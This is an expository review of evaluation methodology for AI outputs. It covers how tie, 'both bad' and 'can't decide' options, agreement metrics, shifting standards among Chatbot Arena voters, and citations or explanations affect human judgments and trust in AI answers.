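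Guerdan and colleagues compare two ways of collecting a rating. In a forced choice, the annotator selects one option. In what they call response set elicitation, the annotator marks every option that is reasonable. For example, an annotator may think that both "yes" and "no" are reasonable answers to whether a comment is toxic, because it depends on the cultural context. A forced choice records only one of those answers.

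Their model has three parts. The first is the share of people who, on careful reading, would endorse each set of options. The second is the rate of mistakes, and the third is how people choose when their set contains more than one option. In symbols,

O = F × E × θ

where θ holds the shares of people who endorse each set, E the mistakes, F the way people choose from a set, and O the forced choices that the researcher finally sees.

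Suppose nobody makes mistakes, and 30% of people accept only "yes", 30% accept only "no" and 40% accept both. If the people who accept both say "no" three times in four, the forced choices come out at 40% yes and 60% no. If they say "yes" three times in four, the result is 60% yes and 40% no. The majority flips although nobody's opinion of the comment has changed. A researcher who has only the forced choices cannot recover those opinions without knowing how the people who accept both answers chose between them.

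This can lead a developer to pick the wrong AI judge. Suppose annotators compare two answers for a school talk, C (short and exact) and D (vivid but loosely organised). They all think either choice is defensible, but 80% pick D when they have to choose. One AI judge also rates both choices as defensible but always picks C. Another rates D as clearly better and C as indefensible. The first judge matches 20% of the annotators' choices and the second matches 80%. A developer who goes by agreement will therefore choose the second, even though only the first shares the annotators' view that both choices are defensible.

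Guerdan and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by having five commercial models rate comments for toxicity. The judge selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable ratings. But the people in their validation data had made forced choices, so the researchers had to infer which other ratings these people would have accepted. The 34% shows how much the rating format could matter, but it doesn't measure what annotators do when they can mark several options. They also assumed that everyone with the same set of acceptable options chooses from it in the same way, which is false if some annotators always choose the longer answer when in doubt.

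One remedy Guerdan and colleagues describe is to add "maybe" to a yes-or-no question and tell annotators to use it whenever "yes" and "no" are both reasonable. Comparisons of two AI answers are harder to fix because an annotator offered "A", "tie" and "B" could find any of seven combinations reasonable, and three options can't record them all. Someone who finds both "A" and "tie" reasonable probably leans slightly towards A, while someone who accepts "A" and "B" but rejects "tie" may think the answers have strengths that can't be compared. With a single tie option, both annotators may give the same response.

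### The case for making annotators choose

Extra options also have a drawback, because annotators who can avoid a decision may stop looking for differences they could have found. The best evidence for this comes from evaluations of sound and images.

Shi, Tjandra and colleagues (2025), in *SAM Audio*, tested a Meta system that isolates one sound in a recording, such as a barking dog. Annotators heard the results from two systems side by side, scored each from 1 to 5 on several qualities, and then answered a "tie-breaker" question about which they preferred. The paper reports that annotators agreed with one another more when they scored the results and then stated a preference than when they did only one or the other. It measured agreement with Gwet's AC2, a relative of the AC1 index that gives partial credit for near misses, but publishes no values, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

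With the tie-breaker, the gap between the two systems' scores also grew by about 0.15 points per item. Annotators who know they will have to name a favourite may listen harder for a difference, or they may just exaggerate their scores to fit the choice they are about to make. Exaggeration in random directions would not increase agreement, though, so the higher agreement suggests that annotators were responding to something in common, which could be a real difference in the sound or a shared habit, such as favouring the louder extract.

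It is less clear whether annotators had to choose. Shi and colleagues describe the question as forced and say that annotators always answered it, but the instruction sheet includes "Can't decide" among the responses and mentions the question only for cases where the two scores are equal. Their result is better evidence for asking annotators directly which they prefer than for not letting them be undecided.

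Shi and colleagues also suspected that if the question appeared only after equal scores, annotators would start giving unequal scores to avoid it. They did not test this, but it shows how saving effort could lead to fewer ties. Annotators in a hurry will choose whichever response takes the least effort, which was "no opinion" in Krosnick's surveys but would be an invented difference on a form that requires an extra answer after every tie.

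Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts compare Chinese paintings on composition, colour and other qualities, with the options "A wins", "Tie" and "B wins". Some experts never called a tie, while one did so in 25.7% of comparisons. Experts who called ties more often agreed less with their panel's consensus. Zhao and colleagues suggest that excessive ties obscure differences in quality.

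That is plausible, but the correlation doesn't establish it. There were only 15 experts, in three panels of five, and Zhao and colleagues don't report its strength. An expert with unusual taste, or one who found the task difficult, might call more ties and agree less with the rest of the panel. Without a tie option, such an expert might guess instead. All the experts had the same three options, so no one knows how they would have voted without a tie option.

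Another part of the work comes closer to an experiment. The same experts had first scored the same paintings from 1 to 5. After a break of two days they compared them in pairs. To put both sets of judgments on the same footing, Zhao and colleagues converted the scores into wins and ties, so that two paintings with a 4 each counted as a tie:

| Measure of agreement within panels of five | Direct comparisons | Comparisons derived from scores |
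|---|---|---|
| All five experts agree | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| At least four agree | 65.6% | 52.7% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.373 | 0.306 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two annotators. The experts agreed more when they compared the paintings directly. On a five-point scale, an expert can give two paintings the same score despite clearly preferring one, and a direct comparison recovers some of those preferences. Part of the improvement may come from familiarity, because the experts had already seen every painting once.

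Direct comparison did not make the experts fully consistent either. When shown the same pair again, individual experts repeated their earlier verdict between 78.3% and 93.3% of the time. So some of the disagreement between experts comes from each expert's own inconsistency, which changing the options offered to them will not remove.

Together, these results give developers a good reason to ask annotators for a comparison as well as scores, but they don't show that a comparison works better without a tie option.

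### Counting ties and leaving them out

Researchers can also change the agreement rate after collecting the votes, by leaving out ties. In the 2023 paper *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Lianmin Zheng, Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, and calculated agreement on the same votes in two ways. When ties counted as a third possible response, two people agreed 63% of the time on the first question of each conversation. When the researchers kept only votes that picked a winner, they agreed 81% of the time. Agreement between people and GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, rose from 66% to 85%. The paper's abstract reports agreement without ties, which was over 80% both between people and between people and GPT-4.

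Chance explains part of the increase. Two annotators who choose at random agree a third of the time with three options and half the time with two. Correcting for this as kappa does gives about 0.45 with ties and 0.62 without. The rest of the gap remains because leaving out ties also leaves out many of the difficult cases. If one annotator votes for A and the other calls a tie, the pair counts as a disagreement when ties are included and is left out when they aren't.

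Both figures are valid measures of agreement. The 63% is how often two people give the same response, and the 81% is how often they pick the same winner when both pick one. The 63% is the one to use for estimating how well one person's vote predicts another's.

*Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (2025) measures agreement about computer-generated music by discarding ties and then, among pairs with at least two votes left, calculating the share that have at least two matching votes. If a pair keeps three votes, at least two must match because there are only two sides, so a two-to-one split counts as agreement and three annotators choosing sides at random would score 100%.

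A dataset can also record a tie when most annotators didn't choose one. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) collected judgments of chatbots in ten Indian languages, with three annotators for each pair of answers and three options. They recorded the majority verdict, or a tie if all three annotators responded differently. A tie in their results can therefore mean either that most annotators found the answers equal, or that two annotators preferred different answers and the third preferred neither.

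### What different sets of buttons record

The same "equal" option can mean different things in different projects. PARIKSHA, an unusual example, tells annotators to use "both are equal" only if necessary, when they are unable to analyse the answers or when both are garbage. If both answers are good, annotators should pick the better one. An "equal" judgment in this project therefore mostly means that both answers were useless or that the annotator couldn't analyse them, and a reader who takes it to mean that two chatbots are equally good will often be wrong.

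GPT-4, the AI judge in the same project, was told to give the third verdict, a tie, when both answers were bad or when they were equally good. Watts and colleagues found that it called fewer ties than people did, but the comparison isn't quite fair because people had different instructions. On pairs where people had found made-up content in both answers, GPT-4 still named a winner 87% of the time. People named one 53% of the time, so they could often say which of two unreliable answers was less bad.

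Four projects show how much the option sets vary:

| Project | Options besides A and B | What the responses cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Watts and colleagues | "Both are equal" | Two useless answers from an annotator who cannot analyse them |
| Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) | "Tie"; "Both bad / cannot judge" | Two wrong answers from a pair that nobody can judge reliably |
| *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) | "Both Good"; "Both Bad" | A considered verdict on quality from plain indecision |
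| Butenko | "Both are good"; "both are bad"; "I don't know" | Too little knowledge from strengths that cannot be compared |

PARIKSHA records the same response when an annotator can't analyse two answers and when both answers are garbage. Researchers therefore can't tell from the response whether they should find another annotator or whether the developers need to improve the model.

In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues similarly combined "both bad" and "cannot judge" into one option, but this mattered less in their study. They used annotators to check the automatic scoring of a test in which AI systems have to stick to a right answer despite misleading hints. The annotators saw the correct answer beside each pair, so few can have lacked the knowledge to judge, and the combined option probably meant "both bad" in most cases. They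 chose it for 8.3% of 1,500 comparisons and "tie" for 36.5%. Sun, Chow and colleagues counted either choice as half a win for each system. That is reasonable for ranking the systems, but it means that about 45% of the judgments have the same effect on the ranking whether both systems were right or both were wrong.

*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, an evaluation of computer-generated speech in Indian languages, lets listeners say that two recordings are both good or both bad, but offers no neutral tie or undecided option. Someone who finds two voices equally mediocre has to call them both good or both bad. Two listeners who judge the quality the same way may choose differently, and they would then count as disagreeing although neither prefers either voice. The ranking comes from a Bradley–Terry model, so it does not use the listeners' distinction between good and bad.

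Of the four experiments, a project at the data-labelling company Toloka offered annotators the most options. Zoia Butenko, a researcher at the University of Oslo who led the annotation, describes it in *Modeling human preference*. Annotators compared 1,242 pairs of answers on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and gave a written reason for each choice. For every quality, they could also answer "both are good", "both are bad" or "I don't know". An annotator could therefore rate both answers as good on safety, answer "I don't know" on truthfulness and still prefer one of them overall.

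Even here, the meaning of "I don't know" depends on the instructions. For truthfulness, annotators had to check the claims and provide sources, so "I don't know" should mean that a search failed. On a site where nobody has to check anything, it might only mean that the visitor didn't recognise the date. Butenko's annotators were also told to skip tasks that required university-level knowledge of a subject. They would therefore have skipped many of the pairs they knew too little to judge instead of choosing "I don't know", so a low count of such responses would be weak evidence of how often annotators lack the knowledge they need.

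The options also affect how well an AI system appears to predict people's judgments. Toloka asked a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, which of the two answers a person would prefer on each quality. It matched the human label 49.6% of the time on overall quality but only 17.95% on truthfulness and on safety. Random guessing would score about 50% if every label named a winner. But two answers about looking after a wooden table are usually both safe, and if the annotators said so, a model that picks either one is wrong. The low scores probably reflect the number of "both are good" labels at least as much as any failure to predict people's preferences, although Butenko presents them as a sign of how hard those preferences are to predict.

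Each of these four projects used one set of options, so differences between their tie rates also reflect different prompts, annotators and instructions. To find out how "I can't decide" differs from "both high quality", a researcher would have to show the same pairs of answers to four randomly assigned groups. One group would have neither option, one would have only "I can't decide", one would have only "both high quality", and one would have both. Some pairs should consist of two excellent answers on a familiar subject, and others of two well-written answers with conflicting facts.

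If annotators read the labels literally, they should choose "both high quality" mainly on the first kind of pair and "I can't decide" mainly on the second. If they use either button simply to avoid picking an answer, the two groups with a single extra option should use it equally often on both kinds of pair. In that case, a researcher who offers only one of the buttons cannot assume that annotators who choose it mean what its label says.

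## Votes on public comparison sites

On a public comparison site, volunteers write their own prompts and vote on the answers. The best-studied site is Arena, which was called Chatbot Arena in 2023 and 2024. Everyone there gets the same voting buttons, so its data can't show how people would have voted with different ones. But researchers can see how more than a million votes divide among the buttons, how that division changes over time, and what the votes without a winner have in common.

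### How Arena collects votes

In the early version, a visitor who couldn't choose between the first two answers could keep chatting with both models before voting. There were four buttons: one for each answer, "tie", and "both are bad", which the site added on 29 April 2023. The site picked the two models, and Chiang and colleagues had it match models of similar strength more often because telling them apart takes more votes.

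LMArena's 2025 post *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* uses the same four outcomes for 140,000 comparisons (which the site calls "battles"). By then the site drew two new models after every vote and passed the winning answer to both as part of the conversation, so if a fluent but wrong answer won, the next two models started from its error.

In an introductory post, LMArena told visitors that they might consider two answers tied or neither up to their standards, and that they didn't have to vote if unsure. "Both are bad" therefore refers to the voter's own standards, and undecided visitors can leave without adding to the data. Arena's current help page doesn't mention the "tie" and "both are bad" buttons, but its *Product Changelog* lists no change to the voting buttons between May and October 2026.

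Some sites have no "both are bad" option. One is Judge Arena, where people compare AI judges. In *Add "both bad" option*, the user ChuckMcSneed asked for the button because the models were "horrible". Another user agreed, having often seen both judges give 4 or 5 out of 5 to something that deserved a 2. Atla, the company behind the site, replied that "A", "B" and "tie" already cover every case without overlap, and that adding "both bad" would open the door to "both good" and "both mediocre". The three buttons cover every answer to which judgment is better, but voters can't use them to report that neither is acceptable.

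### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

A vote of "both are bad" depends on the voter's standard as well as on the answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe this with an acceptance threshold, r. If the voter perceives the quality of the two answers as q_A and q_B, the vote is

"both are bad" if max(q_A, q_B) < r

and otherwise goes to the better answer. (The model has no rule for ties.) Suppose a voter puts the answers at 6 and 4. With a threshold of 5 the voter picks A, and with a threshold of 7 the same voter presses "both are bad". The voter prefers A either way, but only the vote for A records it.

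To test whether voters' standards change over time, Chen and colleagues used 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models with fixed versions, such as dated releases of GPT-4, so that changes to the models would not affect the results. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share of votes for a winner fell by 1.62 points a month, while the share of ties hardly changed. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

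The models on the site improved enough over this period that one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. But "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last, so anyone who used that share to measure answer quality would have concluded that there had been no progress.

In 2024, the stronger model won 66.5% of decisive votes, with a trend of 0.00 points a month, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. A higher threshold for acceptable answers could have changed the stronger model's share. If the battles that moved to "both are bad" had been coin tosses, its share of the remaining decisive votes would have risen. Since it stayed level, the voters who newly rejected both answers would probably have favoured the stronger model by about two to one under the old standard, a preference their "both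 are bad" votes don't record.

The trend is flat only in the later data. In the months after May 2023, when there were few votes, the stronger model's share fell as much as 9.4 points below its May level. Changes in individual pairs could also cancel out in the pooled figure.

Verdicts could become harsher because new voters are harder to please than earlier ones, even if nobody's standards change. Chen and colleagues therefore tracked how individual voters' verdicts changed over time. Among 24,508 voters whom they could follow for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. In a stricter test, which used only votes by the same voter on the same pair at least a month apart, the share rose by 2.30 points a month. The standard error was large, at 0.68, because only 11,642 votes qualified. The study identified voters by network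 address, so some "voters" may be households or offices.

Later newcomers were harsher too. A first vote in August 2024 was 11.6 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" than a first vote on the same pair of models in May 2023. Voters did not become harsher right after a battle that included a strong model, which suggests that standards rise over months of seeing better AI, on Arena or elsewhere.

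The study's main weakness is that its log contains no prompts or answers. Chen and colleagues had only each prompt's language and length, along with labels for code, mathematics and several kinds of difficulty. After adjusting for these, they still found a rise of 1.57 points a month, and the rise was 1.30 on easy English prompts with no follow-up. But people who learn what AI can do may start asking harder questions in ways that the labels miss. Comparing each voter's votes over time doesn't remove this problem, because the same voter may give the same two models harder prompts later. By one of Chen and colleagues' calculations, unrecorded features could cancel the trend only if prompts explained about 23% of the variation in votes, whereas the recorded features explain 2%. A gap that large is unlikely, though the labels are coarse.

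Even if the change is entirely in the voters, it could have two causes. Voters may demand more of an answer, which raises r, or they may read more closely and notice flaws they used to miss, which lowers q_A and q_B. Both would lead voters to press the same button, but only closer reading would mean that they had become better at finding errors. Chen and colleagues propose to separate the two causes by having people judge saved answers with known flaws.

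They also found a way to correct for the drift without knowing its cause. Across the 18 models with enough votes, "both are bad" votes on a model's own pairs rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, with a clear rise for 17 of them. Subtracting the monthly changes in pairs that didn't involve the model cut the average to 0.19 points. By keeping some old models in rotation, a site's operators can therefore distinguish a decline in one model from a general rise in standards.

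### Draws on easy and objective questions

Ties did not drift in this way, but their meaning is no clearer. Arena's rating method has treated a draw as a win and a loss for each model, which pulls their ratings together as if they were equal. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, doubted that a draw shows the models to be equal. They used three sets of Arena battles: 106,000 text conversations, 24,000 web searches and 30,000 conversations about images. Draws made up about 30–40% of each set. These draws almost certainly include "both are bad" votes, because in Chen and colleagues' log ties alone made up 18.7% of votes, while ties and "both are bad" together made up 35.7%.

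Tang and colleagues went through the battles in order, predicted each result from the current ratings, and then updated the ratings. Their predictions improved when they skipped the update after each draw, even though they still had to predict draws. The average gain was 0.5% to 3%, depending on the rating system. With an online Bradley–Terry system on search battles, for example, accuracy rose from 46.28% to 47.29%. The gain is small, but discarding a third of the data would normally make predictions worse. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference.

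Rising standards also pull ratings closer together, because they lead to more draws and a draw counts as half a win. If decisive votes fell from 70% to 56% of the total, the score of a model that wins two-thirds of them would drop from 0.62 to 0.59. Chen and colleagues found about that fall in decisive votes within pairs in 2024.

To find out what draws depend on, Tang and colleagues had an AI model, GPT-4.1, rate 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were more likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty (a risk ratio of 1.37) or 0 for subjectivity (1.35). If 35% of battles on other prompts ended in a draw, a risk ratio of 1.37 would mean that 48% of battles on the easiest prompts did. The most subjective prompts had fewer draws than average. Between these extremes, neither rating made a clear difference.

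Tang and colleagues attribute these ties to very easy questions, which any model can answer, and objective questions, which lead different models to the same answer. Voters would presumably use the "tie" button for such draws. Chen and colleagues' figures fit this, since "both are bad" made up 14.7% of votes on easy English prompts without follow-ups, compared with 17.2% on English prompts in general. If hard prompts produce more "both are bad" votes, then combining the two buttons hides part of the relationship between difficulty and ties.

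Some draws on objective questions may also come from voters who press "tie" because they don't know which answer is right. Tang and colleagues' analysis can't separate these draws from those where both answers were correct.

### Whether close models tie more often

Tang and colleagues also sorted battles by the gap between the two models' ratings and found that draws were about equally common at almost every gap size. If draws showed that models were equal, they should be most common where the gap is smallest. By contrast, Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, reports that the draw rate fell as one model's lead grew, with a correlation of −0.575 across pairs of models on Chatbot Arena.

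| | Tang and colleagues | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One battle | One pair of models with at least 200 decisive votes |
| Closeness | Gap between the models' overall ratings | Distance of the pair's decisive votes from a 50–50 split |
| Typical rate | 30–40% draws | 11.4% ties (median) |
| Result | Risk ratios near 1, and 0.89–0.96 in the tenth of battles with the widest gaps | 21.1% ties (median) in pairs no further apart than 60–40 |

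The different units do not seem to explain the conflicting results. Averages over many votes can reveal a pattern that is invisible in single votes, but Tang and colleagues' risk ratios are also averages. A tenth of their text battles is more than 10,000 votes, so a fall from 21% to 11% would stand out.

The range of the gaps probably matters more. In Lee's median pair, the stronger model won 82% of decisive votes, whereas the average in Chen and colleagues' much larger log was 67%. Davidson's model predicts that draws are most likely between equal models and that the draw rate falls slowly at first as the gap widens. If equal models draw 35% of the time, the predicted rate is 34% when the stronger model wins 67% of decisive votes and 29% when it wins 82%, or 0.96 and 0.84 times the rate for equal models. Tang and colleagues' nearly flat results are therefore compatible with a standard model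 in which closeness affects the draw rate. They show that the rating gap is a poor predictor of draws on Arena, but not that it has no effect.

Lee's tie rate is also so low that it probably counts only "tie" votes and leaves out "both are bad" votes. In the threshold model, a "both are bad" vote depends on whether the better answer is good enough, so adding those votes to ties would obscure any link between ties and how close the two models are. Using overall ratings would obscure it further, because they average over many opponents and may not reflect how close two particular models are.

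Lee's result also has weaknesses. The main analysis covers only 34 pairs, six of which are no further apart than 60–40. Ties also fall more steeply than Davidson's model predicts. If equal models tie 21% of the time, Davidson's model predicts 17% ties for a pair in which one model wins 82% of decisive votes, but Lee's overall median is 11.4%. Something else about the close pairs may be adding ties. For instance, many of them may consist of two strong models, whose answers would often both be right. Tang and colleagues explain draws on easy questions the same way.

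Both findings can be true. Evenly matched models tie more often than unequal ones, especially very unequal ones, but on Arena the rating gap barely helps predict whether a particular battle will be a draw. Neither study measures how close the two answers were. Two equally strong models can give different dates for the Moon landing, and a weak model can give the same correct date as a strong one.

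Inferring that two models are equal because their votes show no clear winner is just as risky. Lee estimates that a 90% chance of detecting a real difference requires about 2.63/δ² decisive votes, where δ is the win rate's distance from 50%. For a model that wins 56% of the time, δ is 0.06, so about 730 votes are needed. With 200 votes, such a model could easily look no better than its rival.

### Votes and the facts an answer contains

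If voters care about information, they should tend to choose the answer with more relevant facts. Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, tested this on 5,103 battles from Search Arena, the part of the site for models that search the web. For each battle, GPT-4.1 read the question, both answers, and passages from the web pages behind the answers, then listed about 12 relevant facts, which the researchers call nuggets. It then scored each answer by how many of these nuggets it contained. The researchers counted a tie if the two scores differed by no more than 0.07.

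They also asked GPT-4.1 simply to pick the better answer. In the 3,475 battles where the voter chose a winner, the two methods compare as follows:

| Method | Same winner as the voter | Opposite winner | No winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting facts | 54% | 24% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 66% | 32% | 2% |

When the fact count produced a winner, it matched the voter's choice 70% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4.1's overall verdict did (68%). But the fact count produced no winner in almost a quarter of the battles, probably the harder ones, so the comparison is tilted in its favor. Still, voters clearly tend to prefer answers with more facts, and other things clearly affect their votes too. For example, one prompt was just the word "Potatoes". The answer on history and nutrition had the higher score, but the voter preferred the one on varieties and cooking, perhaps because they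 wanted to cook them.

The score is a weak measure of whether the facts are true. GPT-4.1 drew them partly from the answers being compared, so a false statement could enter the list and count in favour of the answer that made it. When Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues left out the web pages, agreement with voters barely changed, from 54.7% to 54.8% for wins by one side and from 52.5% to 52.4% for the other. The web pages evidently did little to help the score predict votes. Longer answers also tend to contain more facts, so some of the agreement may come from voters preferring longer answers.

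### What volunteers' votes can show about correctness

Chiang and colleagues checked accuracy more directly. They asked graduate students to fact-check 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models, using tools such as search engines. Each battle took three to five minutes. The original voters agreed with the students 73–83% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 79% of the time in one set of battles and 90% in the other. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors, but conclude that the votes are of decent quality.

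The agreement figures are weak support for that conclusion, because one model was much better than the other. One expert gave GPT-4-Turbo a win rate of 89% against the weaker opponent, Llama-2-13B. A voter who recognised GPT-4-Turbo and always chose it would have agreed with that expert in about 89% of battles without checking any facts, whereas the actual voters agreed in 73%. A test of whether voters notice errors needs pairs in which the better-written answer is often the wrong one.

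Self-selection can make votes either more or less accurate. LMArena argues that unpaid voters have real interest and expertise in their own prompts, including expertise that labelling firms can't hire. This is plausible for a programmer who runs the code from both answers, or a lawyer who asks about a familiar statute. But many people ask a question because they don't know the answer. They know best which reply suited their needs, though they may not be able to judge whether it was true. The voting process doesn't distinguish these voters from experts.

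The data also don't show who chose not to vote. By June 2026, Arena had counted more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. Some of those conversations took place in a mode without voting, but others probably ended without a vote because the visitor couldn't decide. If people vote when they feel sure, the votes over-represent confident people, and confidence doesn't reliably indicate accuracy when an error is easy to miss. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mostly AI hobbyists and researchers, whose priorities may differ from those of other users.

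In July 2026, Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with factuality. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* defines factuality as agreement with verifiable information from credible sources on the internet. For this ranking, Arena labelled more than two million claims from about 170,000 battles and gave factuality a default weight of 25%. The votes can't determine this weight, because it is a choice about how much accuracy should count. But comparing the labels with the votes in each battle would give a direct estimate of how often people pick the less accurate answer.

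## Experiments on which answer people trust

Trust judgments come closer to measuring which answer people believe, something Arena's votes don't measure. Researchers have studied these judgments in two ways. Some show people two answers and ask which one they trust. Others show one answer at a time and vary what accompanies it, such as citations, an explanation or a confidence label.

### A better-grounded answer against a weaker one

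Łajewska and Balog ran the experiment closest to a "most trustworthy answer" task. They asked people "Which response do you trust more?" about pairs of answers to 30 questions, which came from a public collection of test conversations for search assistants. For each question, the researchers produced a better answer from passages that covered the topic well. They produced the weaker answer either from passages about a single aspect of the topic or by having a language model answer without source documents.

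Annotators judged every pair twice. They first saw only the two answers. Then they saw the same pair with a truthful explanation beside each answer, and replied to the trust question again. There were three kinds of explanation, and ten people judged ten questions with each kind:

| Explanation | Beside the better answer | Beside the weaker answer | Moves from weaker to better (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
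| Source attribution | A list of supporting passages | A notice that the answer has no traceable origin | 23 |
| Factual grounding | Passages linked to individual statements | A notice that no verifiable references support the answer | 27 |
| Information coverage | A note that the answer covers several aspects | A note that it covers one aspect, with keywords for what it may miss | 19 |

Without explanations, annotators trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 cases (28%). With explanations, they did so in 165 (55%).

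Annotators favoured the better answer in 28% of first judgments. The other 216 first judgments either favoured the weaker answer or fell at the neutral middle of the five-point scale. At least 69 favoured the weaker answer, because annotators moved from it to the better one in 69 cases. At least 12 were neutral, because the better answer gained 81 cases overall, 12 more than those moves account for. So between 69 and 204 first judgments favoured the weaker answer, and between 12 and 147 were neutral. If 204 favoured the weaker answer, annotators who took a side preferred it by more than two to one. If only 69 did, they slightly preferred the better answer.

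The 300 cases also came from only 21 crowd workers, and six of them judged all 30 questions, which makes 180 of the cases. A result that depends so heavily on six people may not hold for other workers. The workers do seem to have read with reasonable care. When the researchers asked which aspects of the topic each answer covered, the workers were right 425 times out of 600.

No group judged the pairs twice without explanations, so rereading alone may have changed some judgments. Annotators who had just read that one answer had no traceable origin could also have guessed which answer the researchers expected them to choose. Both effects would exaggerate the benefit of explanations. Even with explanations that pointed quite plainly to the better answer, 45% of the second judgments didn't favour it.

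Łajewska and Balog call the better answers "objectively higher quality", but they controlled how each answer was produced, not whether it was true. A model can answer correctly from memory, and an answer based on passages can repeat their mistakes. If a model gave "20 July 1969" from memory as the date of the Moon landing, it would count as the weaker answer. Before the explanations appeared, annotators also couldn't see which answer had sources, so part of what made one answer better was hidden from them. The 28% therefore doesn't measure how often people recognise the truth, and one of the questions, about the best Marvel film, had no ground truth.

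In their written comments, many annotators said they trusted the weaker answer because it was clearer or easier to act on. One praised an answer for its "practical, named resources". Specific examples made an answer seem more trustworthy whether or not they were correct. Broad coverage helped an answer when the extra material was relevant, but one annotator objected to a broader answer to a question specifically about meat dishes.

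People cared about sources when an answer contained facts or figures, but much less when the question was a matter of taste. One wrote that "Sources are not needed for subjective questions". Prior knowledge also affected trust. An annotator who already knew that one answer was correct distrusted the other because nothing supported it. Another, who knew nothing about the topic, wrote that there was no real difference between the two. That reply would count as neutral, although it reflects a lack of knowledge rather than equal confidence in both answers.

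Clarity and practical detail make an answer more useful but don't make it true, so annotators evidently judged usefulness as well, even though the question asked about trust.

### Citations that few people check

In that experiment, the notices drew attention to missing sources. Chatbots usually present citations less conspicuously, as small numbers after the text. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested citations in this form. In March 2024, 303 people each typed ten questions of their own into a website, read replies of up to three sentences from ChatGPT, and rated their trust in each reply from 1 to 10. Each person saw either no citations, one per answer or five per answer. For some of the people who saw citations, the links led to pages that Google returned for the text of the answer. The rest saw links taken at random from other people's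 questions.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, Ding and colleagues estimate that citations add 0.39 points and that making them random takes away 0.27. They conclude that even random citations raise trust.

The evidence that random citations increase trust is weak. By these estimates, answers with random citations score about 0.13 points higher than answers with none. Individual ratings varied by more than two points around their average, so with roughly 900 to 1,000 ratings on each side, a gap this small could easily be due to chance. The analysis also treats all ratings as independent, even though each person gave ten under the same conditions, so the published figures understate the uncertainty.

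Most of the penalty for random citations is probably a chance difference between two groups who saw nearly the same thing. A random citation looked exactly like a relevant one until the reader moved the mouse over it and saw the web address. People did this for only 193 of 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. For such rare checks to lower the overall average by 0.27 points, trust in the checked answers would have to fall by about 2.7 points. Yet people who checked random citations still rated their trust in those answers at 7.55 on average, and their trust in later answers didn't fall. If the penalty is mostly chance, chance could also account for part of the 0.39 points that citations seem to add.

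The experiment gives clearer evidence that people rarely check sources. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one. People were more likely to check with five citations (59 of 101) than with one (24 of 96). They had less trust in the answers whose citations they checked. Ding and colleagues relate this to the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them. On this view, doubt leads people to check, but what they find could also cause the doubt.

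People who notice the source of an AI answer may judge the answer by the source's reputation. Press Gazette, a trade publication about journalism, describes an Ipsos study of a representative British sample in which trust in an AI answer closely followed trust in the news brand it cited. Trust in the answer was above 90% when people completely trusted the brand and around 10% when they completely distrusted it. This correlation may be strong partly because the study drew attention to the brand, whereas Ding's participants had to move the mouse over a link to see where it led.

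### Explanations when half the answers are wrong

Ding and colleagues did not record whether ChatGPT's answers were correct, so their results can't show whether people trusted the correct ones. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, along with four correct and four wrong answers from the AI model DeepSeek R1. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but would rarely be able to solve the problems themselves.

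Each of the 125 participants saw one of five versions (25 people per version) and judged whether each answer was correct. They earned a fixed three dollars plus 25 cents for every correct judgment, which gave them a reason to reject answers they doubted.

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | Correct judgments |
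|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They conclude that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell correct answers from wrong ones.

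Their figures support a milder conclusion. False trust, as they define it, was highest when people saw no explanation. Seeing the full reasoning made people accept 15 percentage points more of the right answers without changing how many wrong ones they accepted, so it seems to have helped somewhat. Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points.

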